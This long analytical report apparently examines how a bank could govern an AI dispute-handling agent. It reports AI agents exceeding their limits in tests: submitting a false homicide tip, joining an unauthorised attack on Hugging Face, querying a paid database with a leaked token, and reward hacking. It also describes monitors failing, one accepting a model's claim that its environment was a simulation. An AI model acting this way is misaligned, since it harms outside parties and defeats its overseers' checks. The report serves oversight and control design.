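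The delay in detecting and reporting the tip is at least as troubling as the tip itself. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to the police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". The police were told 81 days after the tip was submitted, and Anthropic did not know about it for the first 72. The company ended the automated testing process only after discovering the tip, so the process apparently remained in place all summer, while the company was searching its records for other incidents. It was looking for signs of attacks on real systems, and filling in a public form probably does not resemble an attack.

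Anthropic took another nine days to tell the police, which would have been a long delay if detectives had been following up the tip. OpenAI, by contrast, informed Hugging Face on the day it recognised its agents' involvement.

*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that the police learned of the tip from Anthropic, then found it in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded. Anthropic describes the real-world impact of these cases as minimal. That is true of this case, but not because of Anthropic's own controls.

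Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In July it had stopped only the hacking tests, which made sense while hacking seemed to be the problem, but the tip came from a routine exercise that nobody would have considered dangerous.

### Failures with other causes

Much of this has causes other than the distance between the people who run agents and the people who oversee them. A company could bring the two groups together without removing those causes.

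Some of the failures were in security. OpenAI's test environment depended on a software service with flaws that even its supplier did not know about, and Anthropic's test environment was open. Engineers have to fix such failures, whichever department they work in.

Training was another cause. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes earned rewards in training for getting round obstacles in unintended ways, and that this behaviour increased during one of the training runs behind the research model. The hacking test then gave agents a reason to behave this way, because it had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An honest agent should have reported that it was stuck. Anthropic also suspects that flawed training tasks contributed to its incidents. When it froze changes to its training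 environments for about a month in April, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating.

Staff capacity was a problem at Anthropic even before the incidents. By the spring of 2026 the company was producing training environments faster than it could vet them, and a person had to review each one that automated checks flagged. Reviewers sometimes dismissed valid flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use too long. Something similar happened at OpenAI on 27 June, when someone received a warning they could have acted on and let it pass. Better communication between departments cannot solve this problem, and may make it worse if it sends more warnings to people who already have too many. Anthropic's response is to set stricter criteria for dismissing flags.

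That leaves one clear failure due to separation, in late May at OpenAI, and a partial one between Anthropic and Irregular. Both had serious consequences. If the observation from May had reached the people who restarted OpenAI's tests on 7 July, the attack on Hugging Face might not have happened. Separation did not make any agent misbehave, but it helps explain why the agents were able to continue for so long. One would expect it to have the same effect in the bank.

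### What the tests can show about products

The tests that produced these incidents are a poor guide to how likely a bank's own agent is to do something similar. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the agents to hack, switched off safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, and in some cases set them tasks they could not complete. Anthropic's four incidents came from runs that lasted between 10 and 34 hours. The dispute agent finishes a case in about 20 actions and usually has an honest way to do it.

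There is also no useful incident rate to draw on. The three incidents that Anthropic reported in July involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic does not say how many of those runs had a working internet connection. If only a few hundred did, the rate among them would be far higher. The first review also missed an incident.

Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam quoted by Governance Intelligence, objects to describing the Hugging Face attack as the work of a rogue AI: "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards". He is right about that, but he goes too far in adding that the AI system followed specific instructions, because OpenAI found that agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised and then continued. Other agents saw the same message board and refused to take part.

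OpenAI says the safeguards in its commercial products would have flagged the activity. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and surrounding software from those products reduced attempts to compromise outside infrastructure to less than 1% of their previous level. OpenAI also replayed some of the agents' work from the incident through a second model that reviews risky actions before they take effect, and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

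These results are encouraging, and they give good reason not to assume that customers' agents behave like the ones in the test. But they come from the company that sells the products, which obtained them after it knew what to look for. A hundredfold reduction may also leave a good number of forbidden attempts. If safeguards cut the rate from one run in 50 to one in 5,000, an agent handling 100,000 cases a month would still make about 20 attempts a month.

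Anthropic ran the same kind of check on its first three incidents. The filters that block hacking requests in its products would have stopped all three, and a more general control on autonomous actions would have stopped two. A newer monitor, which checks an agent's reasoning afterwards for sabotage and recklessness, would have missed the case that worried the company most. In that case Claude's reasoning firmly stated that the environment was a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. OpenAI's new monitoring also examines agents' reasoning, so it could have the same weakness.

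A company can try to recreate an incident safely, but the model may recognise that the environment is fake. Anthropic built a simulated hacking test that Claude could not complete within the rules, and ran each model on it 150 times. Claude Mythos 5, the model behind that most worrying case, did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. Two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was fake, so the experiment cannot establish what they would do on a real system. The rates are probably too high, because the software running the test was set up to provoke bad behaviour.

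One of the October cases came from ordinary work rather than a test designed to provoke it. A researcher at Anthropic was using Claude Mythos 5 when the model found that a state agency's public dashboard gave every visitor an access token. The model used one to query a database that the agency charges for. The incident was minor, and it is a single case.

### What a survey of other companies could show

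OpenAI and Anthropic reported on agents they develop themselves. A company that only uses agents might hope to learn more from a survey of companies like itself. Suppose a firm that sells controls for agents surveyed 200 such companies, and 120 said they had seen an agent act outside its intended scope.

The seller would benefit if customers worried about agents, which is a reason to look closely at what the figure measured. Even if the seller had picked the 200 companies at random, the figure would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. People who have had trouble with agents may also be more likely to answer a survey about them.

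The answers would also be self-reports, and respondents might use "out of scope" for anything from deleting a database to trying and failing to open a file. A company whose agent overstepped once in a million cases would count the same as one whose agent did so every day, so the 60% would be a share of respondents rather than a failure rate.

Incidents could also be underreported, because people can report only what they have seen. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the police tip, and OpenAI learned of the break-in at Hugging Face before it knew that its own agents were responsible. Both companies have far more expertise in agents than a typical bank. In the hypothetical hotel claim, the bank could truthfully have said it had seen nothing out of scope.

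## Checking an agent's actions while it works

A runtime control can stop an action before it causes an incident, whereas a bank can investigate an incident only after somebody notices it. American stockbrokers have had to use such controls since 2011, and one broker that lacked them lost more than $460 million in a morning.

### Knight Capital and the market access rule

The broker was Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order settling the case, describes what happened on 1 August 2012.

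Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In the days before, a technician had installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched the old code on, so some of that morning's orders switched it back on. The old code should have stopped trading once it had filled a customer's order. But in 2005, engineers had moved the function that counted the shares, and they had not retested the code.

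So the server kept sending orders. Knight made 4 million trades from 212 small customer orders in about 45 minutes. It ended up holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it did not have.

Between about 8 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw on the firm's main risk-monitoring tool that a large position was building up. But the tool covered only trades that Knight had already made. It raised no alarms and did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them. The technology team tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which set off the old code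 there too.

The position built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. If the position grew at an even pace, it passed the limit in about a second.

The SEC had adopted its market access rule in 2010 to prevent this kind of loss. It requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to stop orders before they reach the market if they would take a customer, or the firm as a whole, over a preset financial threshold. The controls must also stop apparent duplicates and orders whose price or size is out of range, whether checked one at a time or over a short period. Knight had checks at earlier stages, but the fault was in the last program before the market, and Knight did not compare the orders leaving that program with those entering it. Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings,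 and the SEC (2013) announced the settlement as its first enforcement action under the rule.

Knight's compliance department had assessed these controls in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the rule. It had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

The rule would work well for the dispute agent's refunds. A check for duplicates, or for the total paid to one customer in an hour, would have flagged three refunds of £180 on the hotel claim. Emails are harder to check than orders, which have a price, a size and an account, because the harm an email can do often depends on what the agent read before writing it.

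### Scoring a step by the path that led to it

Kaptein and colleagues propose a general form for checks that take this history into account. Before each step, software outside the agent evaluates a set of policies. Each policy j is a function:

π_j(A, P_i, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

- A is the agent's identity, along with registered details such as its purpose and owner.
- P_i is the path so far, a record of the type, input and output of each of the i completed steps.
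- s* is the proposed step. It has a type and an input, but no output yet.
- Σ is the organisation's shared state, which holds facts that a single agent's path does not contain, such as which other agents have opened restricted data.

The result is the probability that taking step s* would violate policy j. The function must always give the same result for the same inputs, so that an auditor can later reproduce the decision.

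The software, which Kaptein and colleagues call a policy engine, combines the results into one score for the step:

v_i = 1 − ∏_j (1 − π_j)

If two policies return 0.2 and 0.3, the score is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44. This is the probability of at least one violation only if the policies are independent. Ten policies that each return 0.05 produce a score of 0.40, which is far too high if all ten react to the same feature of the same email. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a large set of policies could block actions that no single policy would.

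Depending on the score, the engine allows the step, blocks it and ends the task, or pauses the task. During a pause, it can request a person's approval or add a reminder to the agent's input.

The objective is to maximise the expected value of completed tasks while keeping expected violations within a budget B:

maximise E[Σ u] subject to E[Σ v_T] ≤ B

Here u is the value of a task, v_T is the score at its last step, and the sums cover all tasks of all the organisation's agents. Kaptein and colleagues define the budget for the tasks running at any moment. If the bank counted by the month instead and accepted ten violating cases out of 100,000, the average score per case could not exceed 0.0001.

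Counting only the last step can miss earlier violations. In the gym dispute, the agent sends its final email at its 19th action and ends the task at its 20th. If that email leaked data, the 20th action could still score zero, and the leak would not count against the budget unless the policies carried earlier scores forward.

The budget is also of little use unless the scores are real probabilities. To calibrate them, the bank would need many recorded paths that people had labelled as violations or non-violations, and Kaptein and colleagues say such records do not yet exist at the scale needed. Their company, Kyvvu, is building a policy engine that for now treats the scores as measures of severity. The paper reports no experiment, so it does not show how well the approach works.

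It does show why two familiar methods fall short. An instruction such as "never email restricted information" is not a policy in this sense, because it only makes some paths less likely. If it cut leaks from one case in 1,000 to one in 100,000, the bank would still expect one leak a month, and nothing would block the email.

Ordinary access control is a very simple policy. It returns 0 if the type of action is on the agent's permitted list and 1 if it isn't, regardless of the path and the shared state. The £200 ceiling also takes the amount into account, but not the refunds the agent has already made.

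### An email after a restricted record

Suppose the bank labels its data from 0 (public) to 4 (most sensitive) and treats levels 3 and 4 as restricted. In a variation on the gym dispute, the agent takes these steps:

1. It reads the customer's message (level 1).
2. It reads her account record (level 2).
3. It follows a link in the record and reads the fraud team's notes on the gym (level 3).
4. It proposes an email to the gym asking when she cancelled.

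One of the paper's example policies applies when an agent proposes to send data outside the organisation. It divides the highest level of data the agent has read by the highest possible level, here 3/4, or 0.75. Suppose a second policy returns 0.2 for any recipient other than the customer. The combined score is 1 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.80. If the bank refers actions that score 0.7 or more to a person and blocks those that score 0.9 or more, the engine holds the email for a member of staff.

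If the agent had skipped the fraud notes, the first policy would have returned 0.5 and the combined score would have been 0.60, so the email would have gone out. The email's wording could be identical in both cases, and access control would return 0 in both because the agent has permission to send email.

To do this quickly, the engine can store the highest level so far and update it after each step instead of rereading the whole path.

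The score depends on what the agent has read, so an email can be referred even if it includes nothing from the fraud notes. That referral would be a false alarm. The bank could check the email's text instead, but it might then miss a paraphrase of the notes.

This kind of check also works only if the agent cannot bypass it. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), a paper by researchers at the Spanish bank Santander, makes it an explicit condition of its design that all material actions pass through the checkpoints. A bank that rents an agent from a supplier and receives only its logs cannot meet that condition, so it can only detect a violation afterwards, as Knight's staff did.

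### What later proposals add

Three later proposals from 2026 address issues the framework leaves open, such as gradual drift, actions nobody has defined and duties that arise after an action.

Marín and Chaudhary address drift in a design called RiskGate. It compares the agent's recent mix of actions with its usual mix, using a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ_k p(k) log₂ (p(k)/q(k))

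Here p(k) is the recent share of action k and q(k) is its usual share. D is zero when the recent and usual shares match for every action, and RiskGate blocks actions when D passes a threshold.

Their own example shows why this is not enough. An attacker makes five transfers of $4,800 to the same account, each just below the $5,000 limit at which the bank requires a second approval. After four transfers, D is about 0.002, well below the threshold of 0.085, because a few extra transfers hardly change the overall mix. RiskGate therefore has a separate rule for sequences, which blocks three or more transfers to one destination if each is below the limit but their total exceeds it.

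In the example, the rule blocks the fifth transfer, after $19,200 has been transferred, although by its definition it should have blocked the third. In the hotel claim, the rule would block the third £180 refund, after the bank had paid £360.

RiskGate also compares how often it blocks requests from different groups of customers, which no check on a single case can do. This matters because credit agents can each apply a consistent rule and still, together, turn down too many people with short credit histories, as De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues show in a simulation.

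Marín and Chaudhary tested RiskGate only by working through its equations with assumed numbers, and did not measure its detection or false-alarm rates. They write that they prefer false alarms to missed violations, but the part of RiskGate that adjusts its thresholds penalises a false block twice as heavily as a missed violation.

Oswal and Cadeddu's system handles unanticipated actions by refusing any type of action that the customer has not defined and recording the attempt. Staff can then review the attempt and decide whether to define and permit that type of action. The system also checks a kill switch before every action, so an order to stop takes effect at the agent's next step.

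They acknowledge that each check delays the agent and that if the checking system fails, every agent that depends on it must stop. They have run the system in a small number of private pilots and report no measured outcomes. They do say that one component, meant to verify the system's records, verified nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. A bank that receives no alarms needs a way to tell whether there was nothing to block or the check is broken, such as regularly submitting a test action that the check should block.

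Joshi and colleagues add duties, waivers and an order of priority between rules. In one example, an agent may not make a high-value payment unless the treasury has approved it. Once it makes the payment, it must file a report with the US authorities within 15 days, unless the recipient is exempt. The policy includes the definition of "high-value", so nobody can raise the threshold without leaving a record, which would help limit authority creep.

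The paper's prototype made each decision in under 10 milliseconds on worked examples, which shows that it is fast enough but not that it catches violations. It also judges actions one at a time, so three refunds that were each below the threshold would pass unless the bank supplied a running total.

### How well such checks perform in tests

Two papers from late 2026 do measure how often similar checks succeed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor that tracks which data each file came from. In a typical case, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the full invoices into a report and proposes to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the agent is allowed to send files, so sending the report is permitted when considered on its own.

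The monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and marked six as undecided. It also wrongly flagged five of 120 harmless actions. Of the 80 violations that only the history revealed, it caught 69 with its record of earlier steps and 16 without it. This is good evidence for the central claim of Kaptein and colleagues that some violations are visible only in the sequence of an agent's actions.

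Hossain and colleagues also used the monitor to block actions. In 120 runs under attack, one agent's completed violations fell from 52 to six. In 120 ordinary runs, its completed tasks fell from 104 to 100. The agents used small language models, and the 120 violations were variations on 24 scripted attacks, so the rates may not carry over to a bank. When the monitor received only part of the record, it caught 51 of the 80 violations that depended on history.

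Incomplete records caused a worse problem in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026), which checked recorded runs from a standard security test against five general rules, such as a rule that every payment needs an earlier approval. The rules flagged 70% of successful attacks and 29% of harmless runs. In the banking tasks, they flagged 97% of attacks and 79% of harmless runs. The recordings contained no approvals, so the payment rule flagged every payment. If the dispute agent's records had the same gap, staff would receive about 79,000 of its 100,000 cases a month.

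More specific rules, such as one that checks where the agent found a payee's details, separated attacks from ordinary work better. But an attacker who planted a single line of text could defeat a simple version of this check in at least 94% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Kekatos and colleagues fixed this weakness by requiring the details to come from the lookup that was supposed to supply them.

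### The cost of false alarms

Even a fairly accurate check can produce more alarms than a bank can handle. Suppose the bank checks all two million of the dispute agent's monthly actions, 20 of which are violations, and the check catches 95% of violations but wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions. It will catch 19 violations and raise about 20,000 false alarms. If each alarm takes five minutes to review, staff would need about 1,670 hours a month, the work of about 11 full-time employees.

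About one alarm in 1,050 would be real, so a reviewer would spend nearly 90 hours on false alarms for each violation found. Better detection would hardly help, since catching every violation would add only one to the total found. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would save about 1,500 hours of review. For half of the alarms to be real, the check could wrongly flag no more than about one action in 100,000.

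The bank could save staff time by blocking flagged actions automatically, but false alarms would then inconvenience customers. If a case involves 20 actions and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 18% of ordinary cases would have at least one legitimate action blocked.

It makes more sense to check only the actions that affect somebody outside the system. The ordinary gym dispute has three of these, two emails and a refund. Checking only those would reduce the monthly checks from two million to 300,000. At a 1% false alarm rate, that would produce 3,000 false alarms a month, which would take 250 hours to review. At the rate Hossain and colleagues measured, five in 120, there would be 12,500, which would take more than 1,000 hours. The engine would still have to record the other 17 actions, because it needs them to judge these three.

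A fixed limit on a total takes much less effort to run, because it produces no alarms until the total reaches the limit. Blocking an action also does not always mean losing work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a test in which fixed checks improved both task success and safety, because they stopped agents from silently corrupting records that the task depended on.

### Asking a person to approve

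Companies often respond to these risks by requiring a person to approve important actions. Kaptein and colleagues agree that a person can apply judgement that no policy can replicate. But they argue that approval is only one step on the path, and that a policy must still specify when to ask for it and what to show the reviewer.

Reviewers' decisions depend heavily on the information they see. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of which were violations. Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt briefly describing the next action approved 55% of the violations. Those who also saw the user's original restriction and a full log of earlier steps approved 32.5%. Those whose display used the same facts but stated the combined effect of the action and the earlier steps approved 24%. The difference between the last two results could be due to chance,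 so the clearest gain came from showing the history at all.

If the bank's staff performed as well as the volunteers who saw the combined statement, they would let through about five of the 19 violations the check had caught. They would also refuse about 2,800 harmless actions a month, because the volunteers refused 14% of legitimate requests. The volunteers took a median of 33 seconds per decision. At that speed, the bank could review all 20,000 alarms in about 185 hours, but with these error rates.

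Staff would probably miss more violations than the volunteers did, because only about one in 1,050 of the bank's alarms would be a real violation, compared with half of the volunteers' requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system which asks for approval hundreds of times can be less safe than one which asks five times, because a tired reviewer approves whatever comes next. That conclusion comes from a model of fatigue, not from observing reviewers, but there is evidence that people behave this way. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the user had switched on automatic approval.

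Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. A bank should therefore be wary of a system that learns from past approvals when to stop asking for permission, since people may have given some of those approvals out of fatigue.

However, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic data showing that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt agents more often. They may be supervising the whole task instead of each step. That approach suits someone working beside one agent, but the dispute agent handles thousands of cases a day, and nobody watches any particular one.

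Asking people to approve each action can work when there are few requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. People who approved each action separately blocked more of those seven than people who had set rules in advance, but they had only 18 decisions to make. The bank would do better to send staff a few dozen cases a day, each with its history, than to ask them to approve every email.

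### The objection that rules require prediction

The policy on emails and restricted records exists only because somebody thought of that sequence. The bank's reviewers did not think of splitting a hotel claim, so they would not have written a policy against it. Critics can fairly say that runtime control only moves the problem of prediction from the test cases to the rules.

Yan's experiment gives this objection some support. The people who set rules in advance could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the agent was working. Of the 148 unrequested actions the agent then carried out, they had approved 133 when asked. Compliance staff would probably write better rules, but they too would have to decide about cases they had not yet seen.

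One option is to refuse anything nobody has approved. Oswal and Cadeddu do this for types of action. That would not have stopped the hotel claim, because reading, emailing and refunding were all approved. The bank could apply the same principle to paths. If reviewers had tested only cases with one claim and one refund, the agent could settle those and pass everything else to staff. The second hotel refund would then have gone to a person, even though nobody had foreseen it. Staff would have more work, receiving 5,000 cases a month if 5% departed from the tested pattern.

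Another reply is to let agents act freely only where the bank can undo the result. For example, the bank could hold each refund for a day and each email for an hour. This gives the bank time to correct a mistake it did not predict, but only if someone or something finds it in time. Nobody was looking at the hotel claim, so a hold would only have delayed the payment by a day. Some actions cannot be undone, such as sending an email that the recipient has already read. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether an action is recoverable, which would at least help reviewers decide where to spend their time.

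The third reply is to cap the total, which is the strongest reply where the harm is financial. If Knight's $2 million limit had stopped the orders, the firm would not have needed to predict that a technician would miss a server.

A cap does not prevent losses below it. If fraudsters took £20,000 a day from the dispute agent, a daily limit of £50,000 would never take effect, and they would have £600,000 after a month. The bank would still need to look for unusual patterns below the limit.

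These replies make the bank's prediction easier. It has to decide in advance which kinds of harm matter and how much of each it can bear, but it does not have to foresee how the agent will cause them. The limits will hold only if the product team cannot raise them on its own.

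## Who should own an agent after release, and who may stop it

Somebody at the bank must be able to change the dispute agent's limits so that bad ones can be corrected. The bank has to decide who that is, who monitors the agent day to day, and who may switch it off when the people whose results depend on it want to keep it running. An agent's owner is the person or team responsible for its conduct after release and for finding and correcting its faults. The bank can also give other people the right to stop the agent.

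### Why ownership tends to fall to the product team

Some firms never assign ownership of an agent. 4igov, a website on AI governance, argues that in regulated firms ownership then falls to the product team by default, because no other group knows what the agent is currently doing, why the firm built it and what behaviour is acceptable in that setting. Security, legal and compliance staff review an agent to decide whether the firm should buy it, and their review does not cover how it behaves afterwards.

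A team can own an agent in this way without being equipped to, and 4igov sets three conditions for real ownership. One is authority at design time, which means that before release the product manager writes down what the agent may do and engineers build those limits into the software. At the bank, somebody would have had to put a figure on a "small" dispute, and might then have noticed that the payment software checked each refund and not each dispute. According to 4igov, firms typically hold a compliance review instead, in which the product manager and the compliance staff work from different assumptions.

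Another condition is a monitoring mandate, which makes a named person responsible for continuously comparing the agent's behaviour with the written limits. The dispute agent's team watches settlements and costs, but nobody on it is responsible for that comparison. The last condition is a record that links the limits, the monitoring data and the agent's decisions. The firm has to design this record in from the start because it cannot reliably reconstruct one later.

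The 4igov essays give no figures on who owns agents in practice. Their argument depends on who knows most about the agent, which the bank partly determines by deciding who sees the agent's logs. The argument is still a good reason to make the product team responsible for finding and fixing faults, but not to let that team alone decide when to stop the agent, because the people who know the agent best also gain most from its results. In a later essay, 4igov warns that a firm with no written criteria for retiring a system will run it beyond its safe range "because no one owns the decision to turn it off".

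### How Singapore's framework divides the duties

IMDA published its framework for agents in January 2026 and revised it in May and June after comments from more than 60 companies. The framework illustrates how a company might divide the work among four groups.

- Leaders, such as board members and heads of department, set the goals for using agents. They also decide which uses to permit, what data agents may reach and how staff should escalate problems.
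- Product teams design and test the agent, release it in stages where that helps, monitor it afterwards and teach people how to use it.
- Cybersecurity teams set minimum safeguards and regularly attack the system themselves to find its weaknesses.
- Users take the required training, follow the company's rules and report faults promptly.

IMDA therefore assigns monitoring after release to the product team, where 4igov expects it to end up. Its division of duties gives compliance and audit staff no separate role, and none of the listed duties is to stop an agent. A bank that copied this division would leave its compliance officer as powerless as before, unless its leaders wrote a right to stop agents into the escalation process.

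Reports from users would not help the bank much either. IMDA has employees in mind, but the dispute agent's users are customers, who have no reason to report an overpayment.

One of IMDA's case studies describes a finer division of work at PwC Singapore, an accounting and consulting firm that uses three agents to draft research sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" is accountable for whether the system suits its purpose and has enough human oversight. A technology risk team advises on controls, and an engineering group builds the system, monitors it and manages changes to the language model. Specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it.

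The bank could borrow the separation between the person who answers for the agent and the engineers who run it. Its head of disputes, for example, knows what a small claim is and could answer for the agent's conduct. PwC's risk team only advises, which is reasonable when a professional reads every draft. An advisory role would be too weak for an agent that pays out money on its own.

### Four arrangements compared

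A bank can arrange ownership in at least four ways. The table gives a rough judgement of each for the dispute agent.

| Arrangement | Knowledge of the agent | Independence | Authority to stop it | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The product team owns its conduct | Deep | Low | Full, with little reason to use it | Quick to repair, slow to suspect |
| The governance function has live data and may stop it | Moderate | High | Full | Quick if someone is on duty |
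| Risk staff join the product team | Deep | Weakens over time | Depends on whom they report to | Quick to notice |
| An operations group runs all agents | Broad but shallow | Moderate | Full | Quickest, day or night |

We can compare them using the earlier case, in which fraudsters make 1,000 hotel claims a month at £540 each, costing the bank about £18,000 a day.

#### The product team owns the agent's conduct

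The product team could find the cause fastest because its engineers know how the instructions handle invoices, and they could probably write a fix the same day. But their settlement and cost figures would give them no reason to look.

Once someone told them about the problem, they would be tempted to repair the agent while it was running, as Knight Capital's staff did with their router. If they spent a week debating whether the problem was real, the bank would lose £126,000.

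#### The governance function may stop the agent

A compliance officer with live data could see that refunds per dispute had risen and stop the agent that afternoon. She has no target for disputes settled that would discourage her from stopping it. But she knows less about disputes and software than the product team does, and she might mistake a harmless change, such as a rise in genuine claims after a hotel chain fails, for a fault. Stopping the agent completely would hold up about 3,300 new disputes a day.

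She may also stop the agent too readily, because she would take some of the blame for a fraud she allowed to continue but would get no credit for the disputes it settles.

The officer would be less independent if she began to run the agent. An officer who has chosen the refund ceiling cannot review it impartially a year later, so internal audit would have to review it instead. The bank can reduce this problem by letting her stop the agent or restrict what it may do, but not expand what it may do or redesign it. The product team could appeal to a senior executive, and the agent would stay off until the executive decided.

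#### Risk staff join the product team

A risk specialist who sits with the engineers would hear about odd invoices at the morning meeting. She could object to a design before anyone built it, which takes less work than stopping an agent later. But she would gradually come to share her colleagues' concern about deadlines, especially if the product manager decides her bonus.

The bank could keep the governance function in charge of her pay and promotion, and move her to another team every year or two. It could also count her objections. IMDA recommends tracking how often people reject or modify an agent's actions, because a low rate may mean they are approving everything. Counting the specialist's objections would similarly give the bank some warning if she stopped challenging the team, although a low rate could also mean that the team had improved.

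#### An operations group runs all agents

Large technology companies have specialist engineers who keep other teams' services running. A similar group at the bank would know where every agent was operating and could switch one off at any hour. It would also see patterns across agents, such as five of them going wrong on the day a supplier updated the language model they share.

The group would know little about disputes, however, and might see nothing odd in three refunds of £180. It would be independent of the disputes business, but its managers would probably judge it by how reliably the agents ran, so it would have its own reason not to stop them. A bank with one agent would also find such a group expensive.

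#### Which arrangement suits the bank

For an agent that can pay out money, the best arrangement is for the product team to own the agent's conduct and for the governance function to have live data and the authority to stop it. If the agent goes wrong, the product team can repair the fault while the governance function, which has no stake in the results, stops the losses. If the bank later runs dozens of agents, an operations group could carry out the stops. An agent that only drafts replies for staff needs only the first arrangement.

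This conclusion rests on reasoning about incentives and on invented figures, not on measured results. The studies of banks' risk officers support one part of it, since they suggest that appointing a risk officer without power achieves little.

Restarting an agent should require more agreement than stopping it. One officer could stop it on a suspicion, because a mistaken stop usually causes only a delay. Before it restarts, the product team and the governance function should both accept an explanation of what went wrong. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests in July without this step.

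### An error budget for rule violations

If a compliance officer and a product manager argue over every violation from scratch, they will soon stop listening to each other. Google had a similar conflict between developers, who wanted to release new features, and reliability engineers, who wanted to keep the service running. It handles this with a number both sides accept in advance.

Google's *Implementing SLOs* defines a *service level objective* as a target level for a service's reliability. The *error budget* is the amount of failure the target allows. A service that must be available 99.9% of the time may fail for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. A Google talk published as Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives* describes a process in which product managers and reliability engineers agree on the target, and monitoring then shows how much of the budget remains.

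Google's *Example Error Budget Policy* allows releases while a service meets its target. If the service has exceeded its error budget over the previous four weeks, the team halts all releases and changes except the most urgent repairs and security fixes. Google describes the policy as permission for teams to work only on reliability when the data show this is needed, not as a punishment.

A budget can also count events instead of minutes. Real Python's *error budget* gives the example of a service that receives a million requests and has a 99.9% target, so 1,000 may fail. After 420 failures, the team has used 42% of its budget.

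The bank could apply the same formula to the dispute agent. If N is the number of cases in a month and t is the target share without a violation, the budget is:

B = N × (1 − t)

With 100,000 cases and a 99.9% target, the budget is 100 violating cases a month.

#### Measuring violations

Software can detect that a website is down, but a person usually has to read a case to find a violation. Suppose compliance staff read a random 3,000 cases a month. At five minutes each, this takes 250 hours, which is less than two full-time employees' work. Each violation they find represents about 33 among all 100,000 cases, so the estimated total is just within the budget if they find three and over it if they find four.

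Such small numbers make the measure unreliable in any one month. If the agent really commits 50 violations a month, half its budget, the sample will contain four or more about 7% of the time. If it commits 200, the sample will contain three or fewer about 15% of the time, and the bank will wrongly conclude that the agent is within budget. The chance of making that mistake two months in a row is about 2%.

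The sample would be almost useless for a stricter budget of ten violations a month. Even if the agent committed exactly ten each month, the reviewers would find none in about three months out of four.

#### What happens when the agent has spent its budget

A freeze on releases protects a website because changes cause many of its failures. The dispute agent started splitting hotel claims without any such change, and would keep doing so during a freeze. So the bank also has to take some authority away from the agent. For instance, the product team might have to stop adding new types of dispute once half the budget is gone. When the budget runs out, the agent might be allowed only to propose refunds in the categories where reviewers found violations, and clerks would approve them.

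Setting or changing the target should require the governance function's approval. Otherwise the product team could raise a budget it had overspent, as JPMorgan's managers raised limits that had been breached.

#### Rare catastrophic harm

The budget treats all violations alike. An agent that deleted 50,000 customers' records in one case would have used 1% of its monthly allowance.

The bank could count serious violations more heavily against the budget, but it would still have no warning before one happened. If the bank could tolerate a mass deletion at most once in ten years, or once in 12 million cases, the budget for that harm would be unused until the first deletion and then exceeded for years. Stopping the agent then would not restore the deleted records.

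An error budget therefore suits only harm that the bank can absorb and put right. For other harm, the bank should remove the permission or set a hard limit outside the agent. It can still count the attempts that these controls block. Ten blocked attempts to delete records in a month would be a good reason to stop the agent, even though they did no harm.

#### The incentive to under-report

If the product team counted its own violations, finding them would reduce its agent's authority, so the team might define a violation narrowly or not look very hard. If it noticed only half the violations, the agent could commit twice as many as the limit allows.

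Independent sampling removes much of the team's incentive to keep quiet about problems. The governance function draws the cases and decides what counts as a violation. Because the estimate comes only from the random sample, the team can report a problem it finds elsewhere without using up any budget. The team may still keep quiet if it expects the officer to stop part of the agent's work in response.

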